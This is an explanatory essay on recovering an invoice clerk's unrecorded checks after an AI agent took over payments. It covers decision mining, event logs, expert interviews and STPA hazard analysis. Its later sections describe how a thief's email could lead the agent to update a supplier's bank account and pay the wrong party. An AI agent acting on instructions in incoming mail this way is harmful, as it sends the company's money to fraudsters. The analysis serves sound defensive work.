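Suppose the tree's main rule is "hold if the supplier has new bank details". It explains 312 of the 480 holds, or 65%. The other 168 may reflect implicit checks, so the company asks the clerk about them in its interviews. It should also look for invoices with new bank details that the clerk paid without a hold, because the clerk may have known something reassuring about those suppliers.

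The software's accuracy score is a poor guide to whether the company has understood the clerk's decisions. A rule that the clerk never holds an invoice would be right for 11,520 of the 12,000 invoices, or 96%. If the clerk held every invoice with new bank details, the bank-details rule would be 98.6% accurate but still miss more than a third of the holds.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma found that perfect accuracy can be misleading. They compared three methods on three datasets, one of which simulated 2,000 machine parts. Each part passed inspection if three measurements lay within the limits on its technical drawing. The upper and lower limits for each measurement make six conditions. An ordinary decision tree classified every test part correctly but found none of these conditions. It had learned fixed numbers, such as a measurement above 19.5, which would stop working if someone changed the drawing.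 A tree that could also compare one column with another found all six conditions.

In real data on travel expenses, the ordinary tree again scored 100%. Its rule was that employees had overspent if the amount overspent was above 10.11, which is close to circular. The extended tree scored only 83%, but it found the sensible rule that employees had overspent if the total they declared exceeded the budget they requested.

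All three methods did badly on a bank's loan applications. They predicted between 70% and 73% of outcomes, mostly with conditions that seemed meaningless. One rule was that the customer's credit score differed from the monthly cost. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma suggest that the real reason may have been missing from the log, for example an offer from another bank. The researchers had to guess the true rule for both real datasets, so their scores for those are rougher than for the machine parts.

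The team leader queried bills that were well above a supplier's usual amount. A decision tree given only the amounts might produce the rule "above €14,000", which would work only for the cleaning firm. The company should add a column that divides each bill by that supplier's average.

A mined rule may be sensible and fit the old data well without being the person's reason. For example, the rule might be that a clerk holds invoices with new bank details, when the clerk actually held them because the emails announcing the new details often read oddly. An agent following that rule would pay a false invoice that came with an odd email and the old bank details. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma recommend having someone who knows the work judge each candidate rule, and accepting that there may be no meaningful rule to find.

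### Decisions that involve several records

An ordinary event log ties each event to a single case, which is too narrow for some of the clerk's checks. To notice that a supplier has split one job into two €9,000 invoices, the clerk has to consider both invoices and the supplier together. An object-centric log can represent this check because it links an event to everything involved in it, such as an invoice, an order and a supplier.

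In *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data*, Goossens, De Smedt and Vanthienen (2024) present IODDA, which they describe as the first decision mining method for such logs. For each activity, the software first lists the data that the activity changes, which might be the output of a decision, and the data that might have been an input. It then works backwards from each output to earlier data that correlate with it, and keeps a combination only if a model built on it predicts the output well enough. Finally, it merges overlapping results. The user gets a diagram of which information feeds which decision and what kind of object it belongs to, plus a decision tree for each decision.

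The researchers tested IODDA on two artificial logs, one with 800 events about publishing books and one with 1,596 events about shipping orders. In the publishing log, IODDA found that a book's quality rating depended on its review score and on how many books the author had already published. An ordinary log organised by book could have lost the link to the author. In the shipping log, IODDA recovered the rule that orders went by courier if they were worth about 100 or more, or if they came from important customers.

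It also concluded that an order's value depended only on the quantity. The real formula was quantity times price, but the log contained just one product, so the price never varied. Similarly, if no foreign supplier sent an invoice last year, analyzing that year's log won't reveal the clerk's rule about foreign suppliers.

IODDA is promising for invoices, but it is too early to rely on it for an inventory of checks. Goossens and colleagues tested it on two logs generated from rules they wrote themselves, and they could not find a suitable real log. The method identifies activities that carry out decisions but does not yet find the branches in the process, so the company would still need a process model. Its thresholds also discard patterns that affect too few objects or show too weak a correlation. Lowering them brings in more patterns, but a check that the clerk needed once in three years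 would still appear in too few cases for the method to find it.

### Comparing rates before and after

The company can also compare the clerk's log with the log of the agent's first 3,000 invoices:

| Activity | Clerk: number in 12,000 | Clerk: per 1,000 | Agent: number in 3,000 | Agent: per 1,000 | Expected in 3,000 at the clerk's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold, then payment | 480 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
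| Return to supplier | 300 | 25 | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Payment after a call | 180 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The drop in returns might be chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine. Chance can't plausibly explain six holds instead of 120, or no calls instead of 45, so the company can be confident that recorded holds have nearly stopped and recorded calls have stopped.

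It can't yet conclude that it has lost that many checks, because some of the difference may come from how events are named. The agent flags three in every hundred invoices for a person to review, or 90 of the first 3,000, and the system may record these as "flagged" instead of "held". If the reviewer returned 60 of the 90, held six and released 24 straight away, the fairer comparison is between the 80 invoices per 1,000 on which the clerk stepped in and the 30 per 1,000 that now get a person's attention. That is still a big drop, but proportionally much smaller than the drop from 40 holds per 1,000 to two.

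The invoices may also have been different. At 12,000 a year, the first 3,000 cover about three months, so the company should compare them with the same months of the year before. The clerk's habits may have been changing anyway. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten healthcare workarounds over time and found that some stayed stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. A graph of the clerk's monthly hold rate would show whether it was steady at 40 per 1,000 or varied widely around that average.

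Some of the holds may have been unnecessary. If the clerk held invoices while waiting for a paper delivery note that the agent can now look up instantly, fewer holds are an improvement. Finding out which holds caught real errors requires separate measurement.

The clerk held 26 invoices per 1,000 because of new bank details, so the clerk would probably have held about 78 of the agent's first 3,000 for the same reason. The company can check this estimate by counting the changed accounts in its supplier records. If there were 78, at least 72 of those invoices went through without a hold. Someone can phone those suppliers this week to ask whether the new accounts are theirs.

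### Checks that leave no event

For 11,040 of the clerk's invoices, the log contains a match and a payment with nothing in between. It would look the same whether or not the clerk had read the supplier's email carefully. The log records no event when the clerk looks and finds nothing wrong, so the company can't use the number of holds to work out how often the clerk checked. If no strange email arrived last year, the log also won't show that the clerk would have telephoned about one.

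Other checks happen outside the system. Van der Waal and colleagues describe nurses at a urology clinic who ask a colleague to confirm a medicine and its dose before giving it to a patient. The nurses are supposed to register this check, but that takes a long time, so they only do it aloud and the check is missing from the log.

The recorded data can also be wrong in ways that hide a judgement. Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, asked 15 people to enter records into software forms, including 675 records that didn't fit the form. The participants used a workaround for all but 22 of these, by changing the data, using a field for something it was not meant for, or explaining the problem in a comment box. Most of the participants were graduate students and the researchers had designed the records not to fit, so the study doesn't show how often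 people use workarounds in offices.

A clerk paying for flood pumps without an order number may have typed "99999" because the system would not accept a blank. In the log, that invoice has an order number like any other, so nothing shows that the clerk made an exception. Before fitting any rules, the company should read the comments and look for implausible values that keep recurring.

### Mining the agent's own log

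An agent's reading can leave more of a trace than the clerk's. If the agent has to fetch an old email with a software tool, the system can record that step. Developers already collect such records to fix faults, but they usually store them in a form that process mining software can't easily analyse. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn them into ordinary event logs. These logs record six kinds of event: a user's request, an agent starting, an agent finishing, a call to the language model, a tool use, and a handover to another agent. An event can also include the cost, any error message and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

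The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, tested this on a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. Eighteen practitioners placed orders and dealt with the agents, producing 371 cases. The researchers had induced failures in some of these. They compared the log with the intended process and found that the agent taking orders had skipped the step that calculates the total. They also compared similar orders and found that the barista agent had estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases but not in four others.

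Of the 18 practitioners, 78% chose these differences between similar cases as the most valuable thing to see. But they only viewed dashboards in a workshop and made no real decisions with them, so we don't know whether the method would help them catch anything. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and newer models may well skip fewer steps.

The invented company could use the same kind of log to fill in the "what does it now" field of its inventory. Suppose the log for the invoice with the new bank details shows that the agent opened the invoice, the order and the delivery note, updated the account, and paid. If the agent never fetched the supplier's earlier emails and nobody had supplied them in another way, it can't have compared their style with the new one. The company should record the invoice number on every event so that it can separate the invoices if the agent handles fifty in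 one session. Vu and colleagues treat a whole conversation as one case and can't split it when the subject changes.

Even if the log showed the agent fetching the old emails, the company would know only that the agent had them available. Vu and colleagues treat each call to the model as a single event, so what happens inside the call stays hidden. Some models provide a written account of their reasoning, which the company should treat with the same caution as the clerk's explanation of how they spot a false email.

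## Interviewing and observing the people who did the work

The rule about new bank details doesn't explain 168 of the clerk's holds, and the log doesn't record what the clerk read before releasing an ordinary invoice, so the company now has to talk to the clerk. If it asks "what do you check?", the clerk will probably just repeat the official procedure.

### Why experts leave so much out

Clerks who are asked "What do you check?" have to sum up thousands of invoices in a sentence or two, and the official rule is the easiest summary to give. Their answers become less complete with practice. In their first month, a clerk compares the delivery address with the supplier's file on purpose and could tell you about it, but a few years later they do it while copying out the total and no longer think of it as a step.

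Some of the best measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. In 2010, a University of Southern California team filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The team then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews and observations that bring out the judgements behind skilled work. The team also interviewed three other surgeons this way and compiled a full list of the steps. While teaching, the experts had omitted an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on that list.

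The figure for decisions matters most for an inventory of checks, but it is the least reliable. The list contained only five decisions, so mentioning one more would have raised an expert's score by 20 percentage points. The list also came from the kind of interview that the study was evaluating, and a teacher may leave something out because the students already know it. But even half that omission rate would be a serious problem for a company that relied on the clerk's own description.

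*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. The surgeons described the procedure from memory, from memory with a simulation, or in a cognitive task analysis. The descriptions from cognitive task analysis were about 70% more complete. If a clerk's own account contained ten checks, an account 70% more complete would contain 17, so the clerk would have left out seven of the 17, or about 41%. There could be other checks that neither method found.

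Experts also make mistakes when they explain their work unaided, according to Feldon and Stowe in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*. They caution that earlier studies found people learned more from courses based on cognitive task analysis, but those courses also differed in how the teaching was organized, which may partly explain the better results.

Clark and colleagues counted over 100 types of cognitive task analysis, according to the website Global Cognition. Two suit an office well. The Critical Decision Method examines one case in depth, and Applied Cognitive Task Analysis surveys a whole job. Both come from research on how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions. Militello (2026) reviews more than 30 years of that research.

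### The Critical Decision Method

The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed this method in the 1980s, partly by interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires. The interviewer asks for one real case in which the person's judgement affected what happened, and then goes through it several times:

1. **The story.** The person tells the case from beginning to end, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt. "Tell me about an invoice that you stopped when someone else might have paid it."
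2. **The timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back and puts the events in order, while the person corrects mistakes and fills gaps. They mark each moment when the person could have acted differently. "What happened between matching the invoice and holding it?"
3. **Cues and options.** The interviewer takes those moments one at a time. "What did you see or hear?" "What did you think was going on?" "What else could you have done, and why didn't you?" "Did it remind you of an earlier case?"
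4. **What if.** The interviewer changes one fact at a time. "What if the supplier had been new?" "What would somebody in their first week have done?"

Having people retell the case is useful because they tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them the first time, then mention them when the interviewer asks about a specific four-minute stretch. Talking about a real case also lets people report what they remember, whereas when asked a general question, they may theorize about themselves.

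The method's main weakness is that people choose memorable cases. A clerk will remember the false invoice for €60,000 and forget the hundred small queries that made up most of the work. An interview also takes an hour or two, so the company can cover perhaps a dozen cases. The company should pick some of these from the log rather than let the clerk choose them all.

### An interview about invoice 4417

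The invented company starts with one of the 168 unexplained holds, invoice 4417 for ten pallets of floor tiles. The log records that the clerk put it on hold on a Monday, four minutes after matching it, and removed the hold that Thursday.

The clerk first says, "There was a problem with the delivery, so I held it until they'd sorted it out." The interviewer then produces the log and asks about the four minutes between the match and the hold. The clerk says that the order, the invoice and the delivery note all showed ten pallets. The clerk was about to put the invoice into Friday's payments when they saw the supplier's name and remembered the warehouse supervisor complaining at coffee that morning that the driver had brought only nine. The supervisor had signed for ten before counting them, and the supplier was disputing the shortage.

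Next, the interviewer asks what else the clerk could have done. The clerk could have paid and asked for a credit, but says this supplier sends missing goods quickly when it is waiting for money and slowly once it has been paid. On Thursday, the supervisor rang to say the tenth pallet had arrived.

The answers to the "what if" questions show how far the check extended. If the missing goods had been worth €80, the clerk would have paid and mentioned it to the supplier later. If the clerk had been on holiday, "it would have gone straight through". If the supervisor had missed coffee, they might have telephoned, but only about something expensive.

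The interviewer can now record the hold in four parts:

| Part | What the interviewer records |
| --- | --- |
| Cue | A remark that one pallet was missing and the supplier disputed it |
| Source | The warehouse supervisor, in conversation; none of the three documents mentioned it |
| Check | Whether the company had really received what the signed delivery note listed |
| Action | Hold the payment if the missing goods are worth much, and release it when the warehouse confirms that they have arrived |

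The warehouse supervisor told the clerk about short deliveries without being asked, so a hurried interviewer who wrote "checks with the warehouse" would have got it wrong. The supervisor could in effect stop a payment by complaining to the clerk. The supervisor still works at the company and still knows when a delivery is short, but now has nobody to mention it to at coffee. Their conversations were therefore a decision point that the deployment removed, even though the supervisor never used the payment system.

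The company should then interview the supervisor and look for a second delivery note dated that Thursday. If there is one, the clerk's memory is probably accurate. The company can also go through the other 167 holds with the clerk, sorted by supplier, and ask which began with a remark from the warehouse. The clerk won't remember them all, but an uncertain answer such as "that one was probably tiles again" is worth recording if it is labeled as a guess.

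### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published Applied Cognitive Task Analysis in 1998 as a simpler method for people without training in this kind of research. It has three parts, which the company can do on different days.

The interviewer begins with a task diagram, asking the clerk to divide the job into three to six steps and say which ones require judgement. The clerk might name opening the post, matching, sorting out queries and paying, and then say that matching is easy but opening the post is not. A company whose procedure puts all the checking under "matching" would not expect this. The diagram takes little time and helps the interviewer focus the longer interviews on the right steps.

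In the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through a set of prompts about things that experienced people tend to do well. There are six basic prompts and two optional ones. For the clerk, they might become:

| Prompt | Question for the clerk |
| --- | --- |
| Past and future | Have you ever opened an invoice and known how the problem had started, or where it would lead? |
| Big picture | What do you need to keep in mind about a supplier besides the invoice in front of you? |
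| Noticing | When did something catch your eye that a newcomer would have missed? |
| Job smarts | How do you get through a large pile without missing anything important? |
| Improvising | When did you find a way to handle an invoice that the procedure didn't provide for? |
| Self-monitoring | When did you realise that you were going too fast, or needed help? |
| Anomalies (optional) | When did all the papers agree, but you still didn't want to pay? |
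| Equipment difficulties (optional) | When did the screen tell you one thing and your own judgement another? |

After each example, the interviewer asks what the clerk noticed, what they did about it, and why an inexperienced person would find it hard. If the clerk says something general, such as "you get a feel for it", the interviewer asks for a particular invoice as an example.

The invented company needn't use every prompt. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?* describes interviews about kidney operations in which the researchers left out "job smarts" and added "anomalies". For each step of the operation, they gave the surgeons the prompts in random order. They also prompted the surgeons with a prepared list of decisions that might arise during surgery. The company could make such a list from the branches in its event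 log, but it would be a mistake to use only that list, because it would steer the clerk back to decisions the company had already found.

In the third part, a simulation interview, the clerk works through a realistic case and explains it. The interviewer could use the email that began "Dear Valued Partner", along with the invoice and a few of the bookkeeper's old messages. At each important moment, the interviewer asks what the clerk would do, what they think is happening, what led them to think so, and what mistake a newcomer might make. If the clerk says "this isn't from her", the interviewer can show a second version that ends with the usual single initial and see whether the clerk still objects.

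A simulation lets the company put the same case to several people. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation Study*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthesiologists work through four simulated emergencies and interviewed them about their decisions, though researchers traditionally use these methods with only a few people. But a clerk at the invented company who receives an invoice in an interview will expect something to be wrong with it. The exercise can show what the clerk knows to look for, but not how often they would notice it on a busy Friday.

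At the end, the interviewer combines all three parts into a table that lists the difficult judgements, why they are difficult, the usual mistakes, and the cues and strategies experienced people use. Much of this can go straight into the inventory.

### When watching works better

Interviews tend to miss things that the clerk does 50 times a day, such as glancing at a delivery address, because the clerk is unlikely to remember each one. If the clerk still works there, someone should sit beside them and note what they open and in what order, what makes them pause, and whom they speak to. An observer would see the clerk ask the buyer about forty chairs, which both people might leave out of an interview because it seemed like ordinary conversation.

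*A competency framework for colonoscopy training*, which is based partly on cognitive task analysis, lists four common ways of collecting the evidence: observation, thinking aloud, "cued-recall" interviews with set questions, and interviews about critical incidents. In thinking aloud, the clerk says whatever passes through their mind while processing real invoices. This is a good way to find out what information they use and in what order, because they don't have to remember it later, but it works badly when the job involves talking or when a judgement takes half a second and the clerk has no thought to report.

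To study quick judgements, the company can record the clerk's screen, play it back the same day and ask about each pause. This method, a form of cued recall, lets the clerk work at normal speed and helps them remember invoices they would otherwise soon forget.

Observation also misses some checks. A clerk may follow the written procedure more closely while a colleague takes notes, and a week of observation is unlikely to include a flood or a fraudulent request to change bank details. The company will learn most by observing routine work and using interviews to ask about rare cases.

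### Interviews by AI models

An AI model could conduct some of these interviews, and the evidence for this looks encouraging at first sight. *Tacit Know-How Made Visible* (Radhakrishnan, 2025) presents a chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that helps small and medium-sized firms turn their staff's unwritten knowledge into process diagrams. The user describes the work in ordinary language, the model draws it in a standard notation, and the user asks for changes.

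Radhakrishnan tested the chatbot on one example, a factory that repairs machines only after they break down. A user described the whole repair process in a single message. An operator hears a strange noise, shuts the machine down and tells a supervisor, who sends the nearest technician. The technician finds a failed bearing, discovers there is no spare, leaves a paper request on a manager's desk and hangs a handwritten sign on the machine. The model took 230 seconds to draw this process, 240 seconds to comment on its weaknesses and 250 seconds to draw an improved version, 12 minutes in total.

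Radhakrishnan calls the first diagram accurate but gives no measure of its accuracy, and leaves expert review of the improved version to future work. The test also involved very little interviewing, which is a larger problem for our purposes. The abstract describes an assistant that asks clarifying questions, but according to the discussion, users must describe the process in detail at the start, and proactive questions are a future improvement. The paper reports no interviews with a firm's own employees. It therefore shows that a model can make a diagram from knowledge that someone has already put into words, which is the easier part of the job.

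In the example, the operator heard a strange noise and shut the machine down, which is an implicit check that the chatbot had no chance to explore. Someone using the Critical Decision Method would ask what the noise was like, how it differed from the machine's usual rattle, and whether another operator would have stopped too. A diagram with a step labeled "operator reports fault" leaves out these details.

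Models have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a current one could easily ask these questions if given the four passes as instructions. But a clerk might not confide in it, and it might miss an evasive answer. The company could reasonably have a model hold short interviews with thirty buyers and site managers, whom nobody would otherwise have time to ask, and have a person interview the clerk. Everyone interviewed should read the notes from their interview, since a model can turn "I sometimes ring them" into a neat rule that nobody ever followed. Radhakrishnan also warns that some firms will hesitate to send details of how they work to an outside provider, and suggests running a model on the firm's own computers.

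### People who have left

If the clerk has already left, the company can offer to pay them for a day or two of interviews. It should bring the log and a stack of old invoices, because after six months away the clerk will remember more with the papers in front of them. Otherwise, the skill may disappear. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx and colleagues call this "uninvention" and fear it will happen when companies automate work before they fully understand it.

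Ford has spent years rebuilding expertise of this kind. On a press call in June 2026, the carmaker said it had hired 350 veteran engineers, known internally as "gray beards", to help with its quality problems. The hiring took about three years, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, which reported on the call, although some headlines made it sound like a sudden mass rehiring. In a statement, Ford (2026) put the number at roughly 300 and also described a multi-year effort.

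It is also misleading to say that 350 people returned. TTNews reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford later told Motor1 that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" (quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). None of these accounts gives the number of former employees who came back.

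The earlier experts may have left for reasons other than AI. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a restructuring in 2019. But Ford's managers say they then expected too much of automation. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told reporters that Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Design requirements are the written part of an engineer's knowledge, so this was like giving an invoice agent only the payment procedure.

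The veterans now run mandatory weekly reviews of designs that haven't yet reached a factory, looking for parts that might fail. Ford keeps them free of daily production schedules, and they also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Carscoops gives the example of Samuel Matt, whose team found during testing that part of the manual tailgate closure on a new version of the Explorer didn't work. Ford also still uses AI for inspection. In *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026), a spokesperson says that one camera system checks hoses and electrical connections in 33 plants.

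Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of faults in the first 90 days of ownership. It's hard to say how much of this the veteran engineers achieved, because Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing, and its largest improvement was in infotainment. Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America, although Galhotra argues that recalls lag behind improvements in quality. The case is good evidence that Ford's managers believe they had neglected something valuable, but much weaker evidence of what the veterans' checks were worth.

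The invented company can copy only part of this. An engineer from a supplier may know how tailgates fail on any car, but an experienced clerk from another firm would not know that this bookkeeper signs with an initial. If the original clerk can't or won't help, the company should ask the deputy who covered the holidays, the buyer and the warehouse supervisor. It could also ask its suppliers what the clerk used to phone them about, since some of them may remember the calls better than the clerk does.

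### Fear of losing the job

Rosenholtz concludes that Ford's veterans came back temporarily to train their own replacements, though Ford's statement doesn't say the jobs are temporary. A clerk who is asked how they spot false invoices could easily suspect that the interview has the same purpose. They might keep quiet about a check, hoping the agent will fail without it. They might also exaggerate to seem harder to replace, saying they read every email carefully when they read about one in ten.

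Before the interview, the company should decide what will happen to the clerk and tell them the truth. If their job is ending, the company can pay them for their time and help them find another job. If it hasn't decided, it should say so, since breaking a reassuring promise will make everyone else less willing to talk. The interviewer should have no say in redundancies.

The clerk also needs to know that the company won't punish them for ordinary departures from procedure. A clerk who typed "99999" to get the flood pumps paid for broke a rule, and is unlikely to mention it to someone who might report them. The company can't promise to ignore fraud, and should say so before the interview.

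### Reasons invented afterwards

Even an honest clerk may give the wrong reason for a decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

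The interviewer can reduce this problem by first asking what the clerk saw and did, and then why. "What was on the screen?" is easier to answer reliably than "What made you suspicious?" The company can also check the answer against the log. If the clerk says they always ring about a change of bank details, the interviewer can show them any invoices with new details and no recorded call.

Another test is to change the simulated email one feature at a time. If the clerk says the greeting made them suspicious but objects just as strongly to a version with the usual greeting, the greeting is unlikely to be the whole reason. It is safest to record the reason in the inventory as the clerk's own explanation, alongside any supporting evidence.

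### When the experts disagree

People with different roles may describe the same work so differently that they seem to disagree. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* analysed an operation to inject cement into a damaged vertebra. Surgeons had 21 sub-steps and nurses had 20, with 18 in common. Anaesthetists had 22 but shared only five with either group. A company that interviewed only the clerk would similarly miss most of what the warehouse supervisor did in the payment process.

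*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes a process that typically involves interviewing more than 15 experts, with the analysis expected to take three to six months. That effort is justified for tools that assess surgeons. An invoice desk may have had only two experts in ten years, so the company has to learn more from each one.

It should interview them separately at first, because the deputy may defer to the clerk if they are interviewed together. If their accounts conflict, it can show both the same past invoices. Suppose the clerk would hold a bill a third above the usual amount and the deputy would pay anything less than double. They may have dealt with different suppliers, or the deputy may have avoided holding invoices while covering a two-week holiday because nobody would be there to follow them up. One of them may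 also be wrong. The inventory should keep both answers and the reasons for them, since averaging the two would produce a threshold that neither person used.

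## Using hazard analysis to find checks nobody recorded

Event logs and interviews mostly turn up checks that people have used. Hazard analysis can also find checks that the clerk has never needed to use, because it starts from the harm. The analyst names something the company wants to prevent, such as paying a thief, then works out how it could happen and what would have stopped it before the agent was deployed.

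System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers have used on aircraft, cars and hospital equipment, suits this job well because it treats people and software as parts of one system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the premise that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of its examples, rental cars with an anti-theft device disabled themselves on a moving ferry. Nothing broke at the invented company either. The agent matched the documents, updated the account as the email asked, and paid on time.

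The analyst chooses the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the instructions that could do harm, and works out how each could come about.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and it should be something the company can control. The invented company can't stop thieves from writing emails, but it can control where it sends its money. It might start with three hazards:

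- **H1:** The company releases a payment to an account the supplier does not own. The loss is money paid to the wrong party.
- **H2:** The company releases a payment for goods it has not received. The loss is money spent for nothing.
- **H3:** The company leaves a genuine invoice unpaid after its due date. The loss is a supplier who stops delivering.

Leveson and Thomas warn against putting a cause or a component into a hazard. If the company listed "the agent fails to spot a false email" as a hazard, it would look only at emails and could miss an employee who changes an account number in the supplier file. They also suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

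The choice of losses limits which checks the analysis can find. With H1 alone, the company would overlook the missing pallet of tiles, because that payment would have gone to the right supplier. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) find a wider range of losses by listing everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, asking what each person values, and turning each value into a loss. The invented company's list would include its suppliers. A small joinery firm might value being paid early in a bad month, and the clerk may have been quietly arranging that for years.

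### Drawing the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of controllers, which can be people or software. Downward arrows show the instructions each controller can send to what it controls, upward arrows show the feedback it receives, and sideways arrows show other information. A downward arrow doesn't imply that the recipient will obey the instruction.

In a diagram of the process before the company deployed the agent, the team leader is above the clerk, the clerk is above the payment system, and the suppliers and warehouse are at the side. If the company drew this diagram from its procedures, it would leave out the telephone and the coffee break, because they aren't in the procedures.

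Leveson and Thomas's method for working out what feedback a controller needs helps find unrecorded checks. For each controller, the analyst writes down a responsibility, then the information needed to carry it out, then the feedback that could provide that information. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid. To detect a skid, it needs the speed of the wheels.

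The clerk was responsible for paying only accounts that the supplier owned, and so had to know who owned a new account. The order and the delivery note don't contain that information, and the invoice can't be trusted if a thief wrote it. The clerk therefore either had another source of information or was guessing. The interviewer can now ask, "When a supplier changed banks, how did you know the new account was theirs?" This is much easier to answer than "What do you check?", and the clerk might mention phoning the supplier.

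### What a controller believes

Leveson and Thomas use the term "process model" for a controller's beliefs about what it controls. A person's process model is their understanding of the situation. When the controller is an AI agent, "belief" is shorthand for whatever its records and inputs lead it to treat as true. A controller with good rules can still do harm if one of its beliefs is wrong. In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's computer switched off the thruster in mid-air because it had registered vibration in the legs as a touchdown.

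Most of the clerk's implicit checks were ways of keeping beliefs accurate, such as phoning suppliers, noticing how emails were worded and listening to the warehouse supervisor. A payment procedure mainly lists actions, such as matching, approving and releasing, so it has no obvious place to record these checks. An analyst who writes down each belief with its source has to include them.

Doing the same for the agent exposes a problem that is easy to miss in the workflow drawings. Suppose the agent checks that the account number on each invoice matches the one in the supplier file, but also updates that file when an email asks it to. If a thief's email changes the file, an invoice with the thief's account number will pass the check.

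The company can compare the two control structures by listing every instruction, feedback path and belief that has gone or changed:

| Part of the control structure | Before the agent | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction: hold a payment | The clerk, for any reason | The agent, if it flags the invoice |
| Instruction: refuse an invoice above €10,000 | The team leader | The agent |
| Feedback: the supplier's answer on the telephone | Reached the clerk | Gone, because nobody calls |
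| Feedback: warehouse gossip | Reached the clerk at coffee | Reaches nobody who can hold a payment |
| Feedback: the usual style of a supplier's emails | The clerk remembered it | Still in the mailbox, but the agent doesn't look |
| Belief: who owns the account | Came from the supplier, by telephone | Comes from a file that the agent updates from emails |
| Belief: whether the goods arrived | Came from the delivery note and the warehouse | Comes from the delivery note |
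| Belief: what the supplier usually charges | Came from the team leader's memory | Gone |

The company needn't spend long deciding whether a remark over coffee is feedback in the engineering sense. Leveson and Thomas note that mistakes about what counts as control or feedback usually have little effect on the results, because a later step covers the same issues.

### Four ways an instruction can do harm

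The analyst next asks when each instruction would lead to a hazard. These cases are known in STPA as unsafe control actions. There are four types: the controller doesn't give an instruction that the situation requires, gives one that does harm, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long. The last type applies only to instructions with a duration, such as a hold.

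For the agent's two main instructions, the table might look like this:

| Type | Release the payment | Hold the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The agent does not release a payment when the goods have arrived but the invoice has no order number (H3) | The agent does not hold a payment when the account belongs to somebody else (H1) |
| Given | The agent releases the full amount when part of the delivery is missing (H2) | The agent holds a payment when the invoice is correct and due today (H3) |
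| Wrong time or order | The agent pays a duplicate invoice before the supplier has had time to withdraw it (H2) | The agent places the hold after the money has left the bank (H1, H2) |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because a release happens once | The agent removes the hold before the missing goods arrive (H2) |

Each entry describes the real situation, regardless of what the controller believes. An entry such as "The agent pays because it thinks the account is genuine" would be a mistake at this stage because it settles on one cause too early. The analyst also includes actions that an existing safeguard might stop. For example, the bank may be able to recall a payment, but the company still doesn't want to send it.

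To find lost checks, the company can ask of every cell, "What prevented this before we had the agent?" The cell about duplicate invoices leads to the clerk's habit of paying on Fridays. Nobody intended that habit as a check, so an interviewer who asked about checks would probably not hear of it. The cell about the missing order number leads to the flood pumps and the clerk's willingness to make an exception. The cell about a correct invoice due today may not lead to any check, since the clerk may have held many such invoices too.

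Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but their claim covers only the instructions in the diagram. If the company forgets that the team leader could refuse an invoice, or leaves out a hazard, the table will have no row or column for the missing item.

### Loss scenarios and two inventory entries

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a correct instruction could fail to be carried out properly. Beginners often get stuck writing these scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure that also helps reviewers find gaps.

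When the cause is a false belief, the handbook gives four ways in which it might have arisen. Here is how each could lead the agent to pay the wrong account:

1. **The agent receives wrong information.** A thief sends an email in the supplier's name.
2. **It receives correct information but misreads or ignores it.** The supplier's earlier emails are in its context, but it gives their style no weight.
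3. **The information arrives too late.** The real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice 30 days after the thief has received the money.
4. **The information does not exist in the system.** Nobody asks the supplier.

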